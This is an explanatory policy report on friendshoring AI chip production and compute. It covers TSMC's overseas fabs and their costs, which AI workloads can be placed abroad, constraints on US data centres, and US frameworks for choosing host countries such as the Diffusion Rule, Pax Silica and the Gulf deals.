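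The first fab makes 4-nanometre chips. (The number refers to a technology generation and no longer matches the size of any part of the chip.) This process is good enough for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Nvidia and TSMC showed the first American-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025. The newer Rubin GPU needs a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC has used in Taiwan since the end of 2022. Arizona will get it almost five years after Taiwan did, when the second fab starts production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

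Taiwan has made 2-nanometre chips in volume since the end of 2025. TSMC is trying to catch up in Arizona, and Wei said in October 2025 that it would introduce 2-nanometre production there sooner than planned, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Trump said that the fifth fab would be the first to make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). This is improbable because TSMC plans volume production of that generation for 2028. To match that date, a fab that broke ground in December 2026 would have to open in about half the time the first one took.

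Wafers made in Arizona also need advanced packaging before they become AI chips, and the Blackwell wafers have had to go to Taiwan for it. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant near Phoenix and plans to start production in 2028, and TSMC's expansion includes packaging plants of its own. Packaging is scarce even in Taiwan, where Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth. HBM and substrates still come mainly from Asia. Until the American packaging plants open, a blockade of Taiwan would also cut off most AI chips made from Arizona wafers.

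### How much more an American chip costs

Estimates of the cost premium range from under 10% to 50%, mainly because they measure different things. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, gave the 50% figure in 2022, before the company's Arizona fab had made any chips. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer there cost less than 10% more than in Taiwan. Chipmaking machines account for most of a wafer's cost and are priced about the same everywhere, while wages are a very small part. Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said the same year that her company paid between 5% and 20% more for chips from Arizona.

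The fab itself is much more expensive to build in the United States. Wei said in January 2025 that construction took at least twice as long as in Taiwan because every step needed a permit, and that some chemicals cost several times as much. A 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, found that an advanced fab cost about 30% more to build and run for ten years in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. It attributed 40–70% of the gap between the United States and its competitors to other governments' subsidies. By that estimate, American grants largely match what other countries already pay.

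TSMC says that new overseas fabs will reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in the following years. If the overseas fabs bring in a tenth of its revenue, a two-point loss across the company means that they spend 20 cents more on production per dollar of revenue than the rest of the company, which spends about 32 cents. Production costs overseas would then be about 60% higher. If the fabs bring in a fifth of revenue, the gap is about 30%. These figures are far above TechInsights' estimate, partly because a new fab must write off expensive machines before it is running at full capacity. The premium should shrink as each fab fills up, but TSMC keeps opening new ones.

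Customers pay some of this cost. Wei has said that TSMC sets its prices by technology and by where it makes the chip, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. With gross margins above 66%, TSMC could also absorb a good deal of the cost.

### Kumamoto and Dresden

TSMC's projects in Japan and Germany are less ambitious. Builders worked around the clock on the first Kumamoto fab, which opened in February 2024, less than two years after construction began. It makes older types of chip, and TSMC is now expanding it to serve makers of image sensors. The Dresden plant will supply carmakers and industrial companies.

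| Fab | Announced | Volume production | Chip generation | Same generation in Taiwan | Public grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 2020 | Late 2024 | 4 nm | 2022 | $6.6 billion for the first three fabs |
| Arizona, second | 2022 | Due in third quarter of 2027 | 3 nm | End of 2022 | Included above |
| Kumamoto, first | 2021 | End of 2024 | 12–28 nm | 2010s | Up to ¥476 billion |
| Kumamoto, second | 2024 | Due in 2028 | 3 nm | End of 2022 | Up to ¥732 billion |
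| Dresden | 2023 | Due by end of 2027 | 12–28 nm | 2010s | €5 billion |

Germany is paying about half the cost of a plant in Dresden that cannot make advanced AI chips. The subsidy may be sensible for Germany's car industry, which lost production to chip shortages in 2021, but the plant will compete in the part of the market where China's subsidised chipmakers are expanding fastest. Kumamoto's second fab is more relevant to AI compute because it would give TSMC a 3-nanometre plant outside both Taiwan and the United States.

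### What friendshoring would cost the whole economy

Economists have mostly modelled friendshoring across all trade, not just chips. In *Economic costs of friendshoring* (2022), Beata Javorcik and three co-authors modelled the flow of goods between industries and countries, and raised the cost of trade between politically opposed blocs. They found losses of up to 4.7% of GDP in some economies. They accept that friendshoring can protect a country against extreme disruption, but their estimate does not include that benefit.

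The International Monetary Fund's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023) collected estimates from several models of the losses if world trade split into blocs. They range from 0.2% of world GDP, if trade barriers are limited and economies adjust easily, to almost 7%, if the split is severe and adjustment is costly. Some countries would lose 8–12% if technology also stopped moving between blocs.

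Much of this range depends on how easily buyers can replace what they lose. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012) showed that a single formula gives the loss in a large family of trade models. For a bloc that stops trading with outsiders, it is:

loss of real income = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of spending that already stayed inside the bloc, and ε measures how strongly buyers switch suppliers when relative prices change. If λ is 0.9 and ε is 4, a typical long-run value, the loss is 1 − 0.9^(1/4), or 2.6%. If ε is 1, the loss is 10%. In the first months of a break, ε is low because factories have fixed designs and few approved suppliers. It rises over the following years as they redesign products and build new plants. A long-run estimate therefore suits a gradual policy such as the CHIPS Act, while a short-run estimate is closer to the effect of a blockade.

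In the best-known estimate for chips alone, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated in 2021 that building complete supply chains in every major region would require at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. The estimate assumes that each region makes everything itself, including steps where one supplier now serves the world. Friendshoring should cost much less, because the Netherlands could keep making the lithography machines and Japan the photoresist.

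### A worked example: dearer wafers against a cut in supply

A 30% premium on wafers sounds serious for a company building a data centre, but wafers are a small part of what it buys. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross margin, and memory and packaging take up much of the rest. A reasonable assumption is that wafer fabrication accounts for 5% of a server's price. Suppose too that servers make up 75% of the cost of a $40 billion site. The increase in the site's cost is then:

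wafer premium × 5% × 75%

A 10% premium on fabrication adds 0.4%, or $150 million, to the cost of the site, and a 30% premium adds 1.1%, or $450 million. If fabrication were 10% of the server's price instead of 5%, the increases would be 0.8% and 2.3%. These figures assume that Nvidia passes on only the extra cost. If it kept its margin at 75%, each extra dollar spent on wafers would add four dollars to the price, and the site would cost 1.5% or 4.5% more with fabrication at 5% of the server's price. Even 4.5% is a modest increase for the most expensive kind of data centre.

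A government would do better to compare the yearly premium for all moved production with the expected loss from a crisis. TSMC's 2026 revenue should be about $176 billion. Moving production worth a fifth of that would cost an extra $3.5 billion a year at a 10% premium and $10.6 billion at 30%, before any grants.

On the other side, the 2021 industry study estimated that losing Taiwan's contract chipmakers for a year would cost electronics companies $490 billion in revenue. TSMC's sales have grown about fivefold since 2019, so a loss of $2.5 trillion may be closer to today's exposure. If the moved fabs could prevent a fifth of the loss, the expected saving each year would be:

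| Chance of a year-long cut, per year | Saving if the loss is $490 billion | Saving if the loss is $2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 3% | $2.9 billion | $15 billion |
| 5% | $4.9 billion | $25 billion |

At the lower loss, a 10% premium pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a cut is above 3.6%, and a 30% premium only if it is almost 11% or higher. At the higher loss, the thresholds fall to 0.7% and 2.1%. The case for moving production is therefore strong at a 10% premium, but at 30% it depends on disputed guesses about war. Lost revenue is only a rough measure of economic harm, because it leaves out the costs companies would save and the losses customers would suffer.

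For AI chips, the Arizona fabs would prevent very little of the loss until the nearby packaging plants open, so the assumption that a fifth of production abroad prevents a fifth of the loss is the one most likely to fail. Packaging is therefore a better use of the next subsidy than another fab, especially as packaging plants are cheaper to build.

### Taiwan's objection

Many Taiwanese object to moving fabs abroad because they see the chip industry as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a reason to defend the island and China a reason not to attack it. Former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling out TSMC after the company announced a large investment in the United States in March 2025. China makes a similar accusation, which suits its aim of dividing Taiwan from the United States.

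The dispute intensified when Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs from Taiwan. He argued that America could not protect the island if it depended on it for chips. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected an even split. In February 2026 she called a later American target of 40% impossible, saying that the industry's network of suppliers and engineers had taken decades to build.

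Defenders of the investment reply that the shield was never very reliable. China's claim to Taiwan is political and much older than TSMC, and American export controls have already cut China off from many of the island's best chips, so China has less to lose by attacking. The United States also has military reasons to keep China from taking Taiwan. Refusing to invest could bring tariffs and anger the only country likely to come to Taiwan's aid. These replies don't fully answer the objection, because if Taiwan's chips have any influence on Washington's decision to defend the island, reducing America's need for them must weaken that influence somewhat.

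Advanced chip production is moving out of Taiwan slowly. TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, against five or six overseas, and Taiwanese officials say its foreign plants must stay two generations behind those in Taiwan. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin expects Taiwan to have about 85% of the combined Taiwanese and American capacity for advanced chips in 2030 and 80% in 2036. On that forecast, Taiwan would keep most of its "silicon shield" (the protection its chip industry offers against attack) for at least another decade, and the United States would remain exposed to a blockade of the island for just as long.

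## Deciding which computing work can be done abroad

Companies can install finished AI chips in almost any country with enough electricity, so a government that wants to friendshore compute has to decide what work it is willing to have done abroad. Brookings describes this as deciding which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions.

The work falls into four kinds. Frontier training builds the most advanced models. In research inference, an AI company runs models for its own purposes, such as testing them, generating training data or writing code. Customer inference answers requests from the public and from businesses. Government and military use ranges from processing tax returns to analysing intelligence. For each kind, a policymaker can ask:

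1. Does the work have to be near its users?
2. Does any law require it to stay in a particular country?
3. How much would theft or loss cost?
4. How quickly could it move somewhere else?

### Distance and delay

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, converts this into a delay of 5 milliseconds (ms) per 1,000 km in one direction. A request has to reach the data centre and the answer has to come back, so:

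added delay = 2 × distance ÷ 200,000 km per second

For 10,000 km, roughly the distance from Paris to Tokyo, the delay is 100 milliseconds. The actual delay is usually longer because cables rarely follow the shortest route and network equipment adds some time.

A chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer, so its users would hardly notice another 100 ms of network delay. An AI agent that sends 1,000 requests, one after another, to a distant model would take 100 seconds longer, which is little for a task that takes hours. The delay matters more when a machine has to react to its surroundings. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 100 ms. People in conversation typically leave gaps of only about 200 ms, so the delay would also make live translation worse.

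Phillips-Robins and colleagues say delay is not a significant factor in most AI use today, and the arithmetic supports this. They expect it to matter more as self-driving cars, industrial robots and real-time intelligence analysis spread. Some of those systems, however, can run on onboard computers. Brookings, by contrast, describes inference in general as sensitive to delay.

Training can be done at any distance from users, but the chips have to be close to each other. Cruzes calculates that a 1 ms round-trip limit confines a cluster to a radius of about 50 km. Google nevertheless trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, keeping the most frequent exchanges within each site, so Cruzes's conclusion that companies cannot spread frontier training across distant sites is too strong. Splitting a training run between continents would still be inefficient, so a government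 should expect each run to go to one country.

### Laws about where data must stay

Many countries require some data to stay within their borders. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. Australia bars operators of its national health records system from keeping the records abroad. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data in the country. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows personal data to be sent abroad if the recipient offers approved protection. But in 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States, both times because of American surveillance.

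The United States has similar rules for its own data. Cloud companies that work for the Pentagon must keep its data in the United States or on military premises unless a contracting officer approves another location.

These laws give companies a reason to run inference in a customer's country even when delay doesn't matter. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, counts data residency and sovereignty rules among the most important sources of friction between allies cooperating on AI. It also describes a fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on American AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. A residency law doesn't remove that danger if an American company runs the local data centre.

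Fewer data residency rules apply to training, because developers can usually choose what data to use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that copyright law may make training difficult in some countries.

### When two governments claim the same data

The 2018 CLOUD Act requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid American order, wherever they store it. Microsoft had been fighting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and the Act settled the dispute in the government's favour.

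The GDPR allows a company to send personal data abroad in response to a foreign court order only if the order rests on an international agreement or the company has another ground under the GDPR. An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt could therefore receive a US order for a customer's records and be held in contempt by an American court if it refuses, or fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover by European regulators if it complies.

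The host country can also cause the conflict. Brookings warns that host governments may be able to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always match US interests. In early 2025, Britain reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. US law generally forbids American providers to give foreign governments the contents of messages directly. The CLOUD Act lifts that ban for countries that sign an agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia have done.

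The Act also lets a provider challenge an American order that would make it break another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement and the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. In other cases, judges weigh the two countries' interests themselves.

The agreements deal with evidence of serious crime. They were not designed for cases where a host government wants a copy of a model's weights or orders a company to keep serving a customer under US sanctions. A contract with the host can't override either country's law, so it is safest to keep the most sensitive data and models off the site.

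### What theft or loss would cost

Brookings' August 2026 paper lists four risks of putting AI infrastructure overseas: theft or sabotage, host-country law, long-term dependency and physical attack. It doesn't estimate how likely each risk is. The paper is the first in a series, and Google's charitable arm funds the project.

A thief could take model weights, training data or chips, and a saboteur could secretly alter a model. Brookings considers research inference alongside training because both are part of developing frontier models. Customer inference also exposes weights to theft, because the servers that answer customers hold a copy of them. The harm from a theft therefore depends heavily on which model is at the site. A company risks less by running an older model abroad than its newest one, and weights it has already published need no protection from theft.

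Dependency builds up more slowly. If much of America's training capacity were in one country, that country's government could use it as leverage in a dispute. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, and warns that the United States might have to make new commitments to defend the sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues present the same leverage as a benefit for hosts, arguing that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could probably do real harm by taking it offline. Allies may host data centres partly to gain leverage that American planners would want to limit.

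Physical attack is the one danger that a host cannot promise away, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 made plain.

The damage from any of these also depends on how fast the work could move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes. Finding chips to run it on is much harder. A company can move customer inference within hours if it has spare capacity elsewhere. It can restart an interrupted training run from the last saved copy, but only on a cluster of similar size. If none is free, building one takes about two years, even in a country that builds quickly.

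### What limits building in the United States

Most of this work could stay in the United States if developers could build enough data centres there. The main obstacles are electricity and local opposition.

Large electricity users in Texas had requested 438 GW of connections by June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The whole US grid has about 1,250 GW of generating capacity. Many of these requests are speculative, and industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centre requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. But supply is slow to grow. New power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two years in 2000–07, and large transformers take more than two years to arrive.

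Federal regulators are trying to speed up grid connections. Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to reform or justify their terms for large users. One of them, PJM, which serves 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, had planned to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory. PJM then proposed to study new users and new power plants in a single one-year review, according to a November report, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). A quicker review would help, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for transformers.

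Developers can avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Gas plants also need air permits, often from agencies that state governors control.

Governors are under pressure to use that control. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured restrictions or opposed development, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. Critics complain about power bills, water use, noise and pollution. By early December, these were among the main restrictions:

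- **New York:** in July the governor imposed the first statewide moratorium, on projects above 50 MW, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). It lasts up to a year. A stricter law was on its way to her desk in December, Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reports.
- **Texas:** Governor Greg Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres in September and lost his re-election in November. The state had resumed issuing permits by 16 November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents.
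- **Oregon:** the governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.
- **Memphis:** the city where Colossus 2 stands adopted a 135-day pause in October, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. These states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41% of the US total. Texas accounts for 88.4 GW of that, and without it the share falls to about 18%. How much capacity is paused therefore depends heavily on what Hinojosa and the Texas legislature, which has a Republican Senate, agree.

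These pauses are unlikely to drive most of the work abroad. They are aimed at new projects, so the 56.7 GW already under construction is less exposed. Before the election, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, in Tom's Hardware, put the capacity held up by local bans at 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW expected to open in 2027. About 228 GW of planned capacity is in states with no statewide pause in place or promised. Much of that capacity will never be built, but developers can try many other states before looking abroad.

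Data centres may meet the same opposition overseas as at home. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports moratoriums in many jurisdictions around the world. Singapore, for example, paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022.

### Should frontier training stay at home?

The argument for keeping frontier training at home is that such training gains nothing from being near customers and puts a company's most valuable secrets in one place. President Biden favoured this approach in his January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, which offered federal land for frontier data centres, partly so that the United States would not depend on other countries' infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order that July, two months after announcing the Gulf agreements. Brookings urges caution about frontier work abroad but doesn't say all of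 it must stay in the United States.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for spreading compute among allies. They doubt that the United States can build everything itself, and they think a network of sites would be more resilient because it would have no single point of failure. Allies could contribute electricity, such as Canadian hydropower, and share the political burden of hosting data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would still work with the Gulf states but warn against relying on them too heavily.

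One side emphasises the danger of losing computing capacity and the other the danger of model theft, and spreading work across sites reduces the first risk but increases the second. Suppose each site has a 2% chance each year of being knocked out and a separate 2% chance of having its model weights stolen. With all the work at one site, there is a 2% chance of losing all the capacity. If five sites share the work and their risks are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is almost zero. But if all five hold the same weights, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

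For the United States, this favours keeping the newest models at a few well-guarded domestic sites for as long as the country can power those sites. American companies can also spread their sites across a continent, so they rely less on allies for resilience than companies in a small country do. Running models for customers is better suited to going abroad, since an outage is often a bigger worry than theft, especially with older models.

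Allies can apply the same reasoning to themselves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country whose armed forces rely on foreign compute could lose access to it in a crisis, so an ally has good reason to keep its military work at home, even when it could use a data centre in the United States. The table applies the four questions from the American side.

| Work | Must it be near users? | Main legal limit | Cost of theft or loss | Time to move | Conditions for going abroad |
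|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | No | Copyright law in some countries | Very high | Up to years if no similar cluster is free | A close ally, if US power would come too late; security as strict as at home; a backup cluster elsewhere |
| Research inference | No | Few | Very high for unreleased models | Days, with spare chips | As for training if the models are unreleased; otherwise as for customer inference |
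| Customer inference, newest models | Only if it must react quickly | Data residency | High, because the site holds the weights | Hours, with spare chips | A trusted host, strong protection for the weights and spare capacity elsewhere |
| Customer inference, older or public models | Only if it must react quickly | Data residency | Low to moderate | Hours, with spare chips | Most countries where export rules allow the chips |
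| Civilian government use | Rarely | Often has to stay in the country | High for sensitive records | Days to weeks | Legal permission and a clear agreement on who can demand the data |
| Military and intelligence use | Sometimes, near operations | Usually home territory or military premises | Very high | Slow, because few sites have clearance | The country's own bases, or a specific agreement with a close ally |

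## Choosing the host countries

A government that wants to limit sensitive work to "close allies" must first decide which countries qualify. The United States has tried three methods since January 2025, and a country can do well under one and badly under another. The Biden administration wrote a legal list of favoured countries. The Trump administration formed a group of countries called Pax Silica and also made deals with individual governments, especially in the Gulf.

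### A legal list: the AI Diffusion Rule

The list appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, known as BIS, runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. Its rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement for some destinations. Countries fell into three tiers:

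- **Favoured partners:** ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), plus the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these 18 countries could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on to prohibited users.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau:** these include China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse a licence.
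- **Everyone else:** BIS would normally grant licences until the country reached a cap.

BIS gave two criteria for favoured status. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or user not allowed to have them. The country also needed companies that would use advanced AI in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its allies. The rule set no measurable threshold for either criterion, so a country left off the list could not easily tell what it had to do to be added.

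The caps used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so dividing a cap by that figure gives the number of H100-equivalents:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

| Buyer in a country outside the favoured group | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the exception for small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
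| All buyers with ordinary licences in one country, 2025–27 | 790 million in total | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion in total | 100,000 |
| One specially approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million in total | 40,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion in total | 320,000 |

The national cap was 50,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 5% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the Memphis site. The approved companies had allowances that did not count towards the cap, but they had to pass a demanding review and accept security conditions. BIS set those allowances so that each company's cluster would stay about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

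Large cloud companies from the favoured countries could apply for a broader approval that let them build almost anywhere. BIS limited them by share instead of by number, so a company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

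Suppose an American company owned 4 million H100-equivalents. It could install up to 280,000 of them in India and up to 1 million in all the less favoured countries combined, and it would have to keep at least 2 million at home. India could get over five times as much compute from this company as all Indian buyers together could import under ordinary licences. To build a site in the UAE as large as Colossus 2, a company would need to own almost 16 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

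The 7% limit was a sensible response to the danger of dependency, because a host that seized or switched off an American company's data centres could take only a small part of that company's capacity. A country-wide cap did less to reduce that danger, and it fell hardest on local companies that wanted their own chips.

### Why partners and companies objected

The list left out 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. The European Commission complained that the rule restricted some member states, and said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The rule also treated companies in the EU's single market unequally. A Polish company would have needed a licence even for a data centre in Germany, because the exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where it put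 the chips.

Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries unsure of getting American chips would turn to China for AI infrastructure. That argument was weak in 2025, because China had few chips to spare. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. The argument gets stronger as Chinese production grows, which matters because BIS had set its caps three years ahead.

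BIS justified the rule by arguing that chips can leak from friendly countries too, since Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no restrictions. It argued that a worldwide licence requirement would at least let the government see where chips were going. The rule was also predictable, since any company could look up its limit for 2027. But it gave dozens of friendly countries second-class status with little explanation, and the Trump administration cited the damage to diplomatic relations as a reason for dropping it. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

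### A club: Pax Silica

The Trump administration preferred to let countries sign up, through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative led by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE followed in January. India joined in February, on the last day of its AI summit, sooner than Bhandari had expected in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026).

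The group grew fastest at its second summit, in June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, for a total of 24 signatories. By November the reported total was 27, counting the EU as one. Taiwan and Canada aren't full signatories, although the Diffusion Rule had favoured both. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

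The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding, and its promises are mild. Governments say they want to reduce excessive dependencies, protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity, and build trusted data centres and fibre-optic cables. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't specify a number of chips, an exemption from export licences or a test for admission.

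The wording has also changed. The December 2025 version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. A copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that paragraph, perhaps because some governments found it awkward to sign a text that included it.

Members get a place in joint projects and some American funding, but no guaranteed access to American AI. Kerry argued in a July 2026 article that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. A host that has organised its economy around American models has reason to worry about such embargoes, whatever agreements it has signed.

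Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean reports these complaints in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind. Its loose terms let countries that would never accept a treaty join quickly, but they also make membership weak evidence of how safe a data centre would be in a given country.

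A government may also sign on while many of its citizens object. The Philippines has joined, and the Pax Silica hub planned there would cover an area of about 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the proposal in November, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). Protesters had already gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August.

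### From open membership to a choice of sides

At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI and commits signatories to less than the main declaration does. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) treated the statement as a sign of the group's growing reach.

In August, Reuters reported on a leaked State Department draft letter to the countries that had signed this statement. The letter warned them against joining both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives, saying that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*). It called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" and said that countries that also joined China's organisation would lose access to investment opportunities reserved for members.

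This was a stricter test than anything in the declaration, which doesn't name China. The test makes some sense, since a country that helps plan a trusted supply chain might share what it learns with a rival. But it also changes what the club measures, because a government with excellent chip security could fail for joining a Chinese forum, while one with weak customs controls could pass.

### The San Francisco Declaration

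On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The State Department said in a press release that the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it" (quoted in Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026).

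The San Francisco Declaration describes the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that its signatories agree need protection. The technologies include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing equipment whose theft or transfer would give a hostile country a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. A data centre depends on both, so a host that took the declaration seriously would guard the power supply and cables as well as the chips. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national rules. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the aim as fighting unauthorised transfer and misuse, the main American worry about Emirati data centres.

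The declaration proposes five working groups:

1. policies that encourage innovation
2. the use of advanced AI in important industries
3. cooperation across the technology supply chain
4. "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
5. security and resilience

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the agreement leaves open how governments will carry out these commitments. Until the fifth group agrees on something like a common inspection standard, a country can sign without changing how it guards its servers.

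Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the San Francisco Declaration later that week, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖*, 2026). Five of the first ten signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) would have faced caps on chips under the Diffusion Rule, so in less than two years the United States went from planning to limit these countries' chips to asking them to help protect the supply.

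### Deals with individual countries: the dispute over the Gulf

A government can also negotiate with each host separately instead of sorting countries into general categories. President Trump did this in May 2025 with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Emirati plan includes a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, several times the size of any AI data centre now running.

Supporters of the Gulf deals first point to how quickly data centres can be built there. The authorities in Abu Dhabi control land, permits and electricity, and no local ballot can stop a project. The United Arab Emirates has gas, cheap solar power and a 5.6 GW nuclear plant. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage well over $1 trillion, so they can pay for a site that would strain the finances of even a large technology company. These advantages appeal to American developers facing long waits for power at home.

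Supporters also say that the alternative to the deals is Chinese influence. The UAE has shown that it will give up Chinese technology for American chips. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time of the deals, argued that smuggling would be easy to detect because inspectors could count the server racks.

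Opponents of placing data centres in the UAE doubt that the break with China is complete. China is one of the UAE's largest trading partners, and the two countries' air forces have trained together since 2023. Counting racks would reveal stolen hardware, but a Chinese company could use the chips remotely without moving them. Checking who the customers are is harder, and depends on the operator's records and on whether the host country lets anyone inspect them.

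A separate objection is that an authoritarian host could use the compute for domestic surveillance. In 2021, three former members of the US intelligence community and military settled US charges over hacking services they had provided for an Emirati company. Reuters had reported that the wider operation targeted activists and journalists. More compute could help such a state search phone records and camera footage. But these tasks need far less compute than frontier training does, so limiting the size of a data centre would do little to prevent them. Rules about who may use the site, and for what, would matter more, though an authoritarian host has little reason to enforce them against itself.

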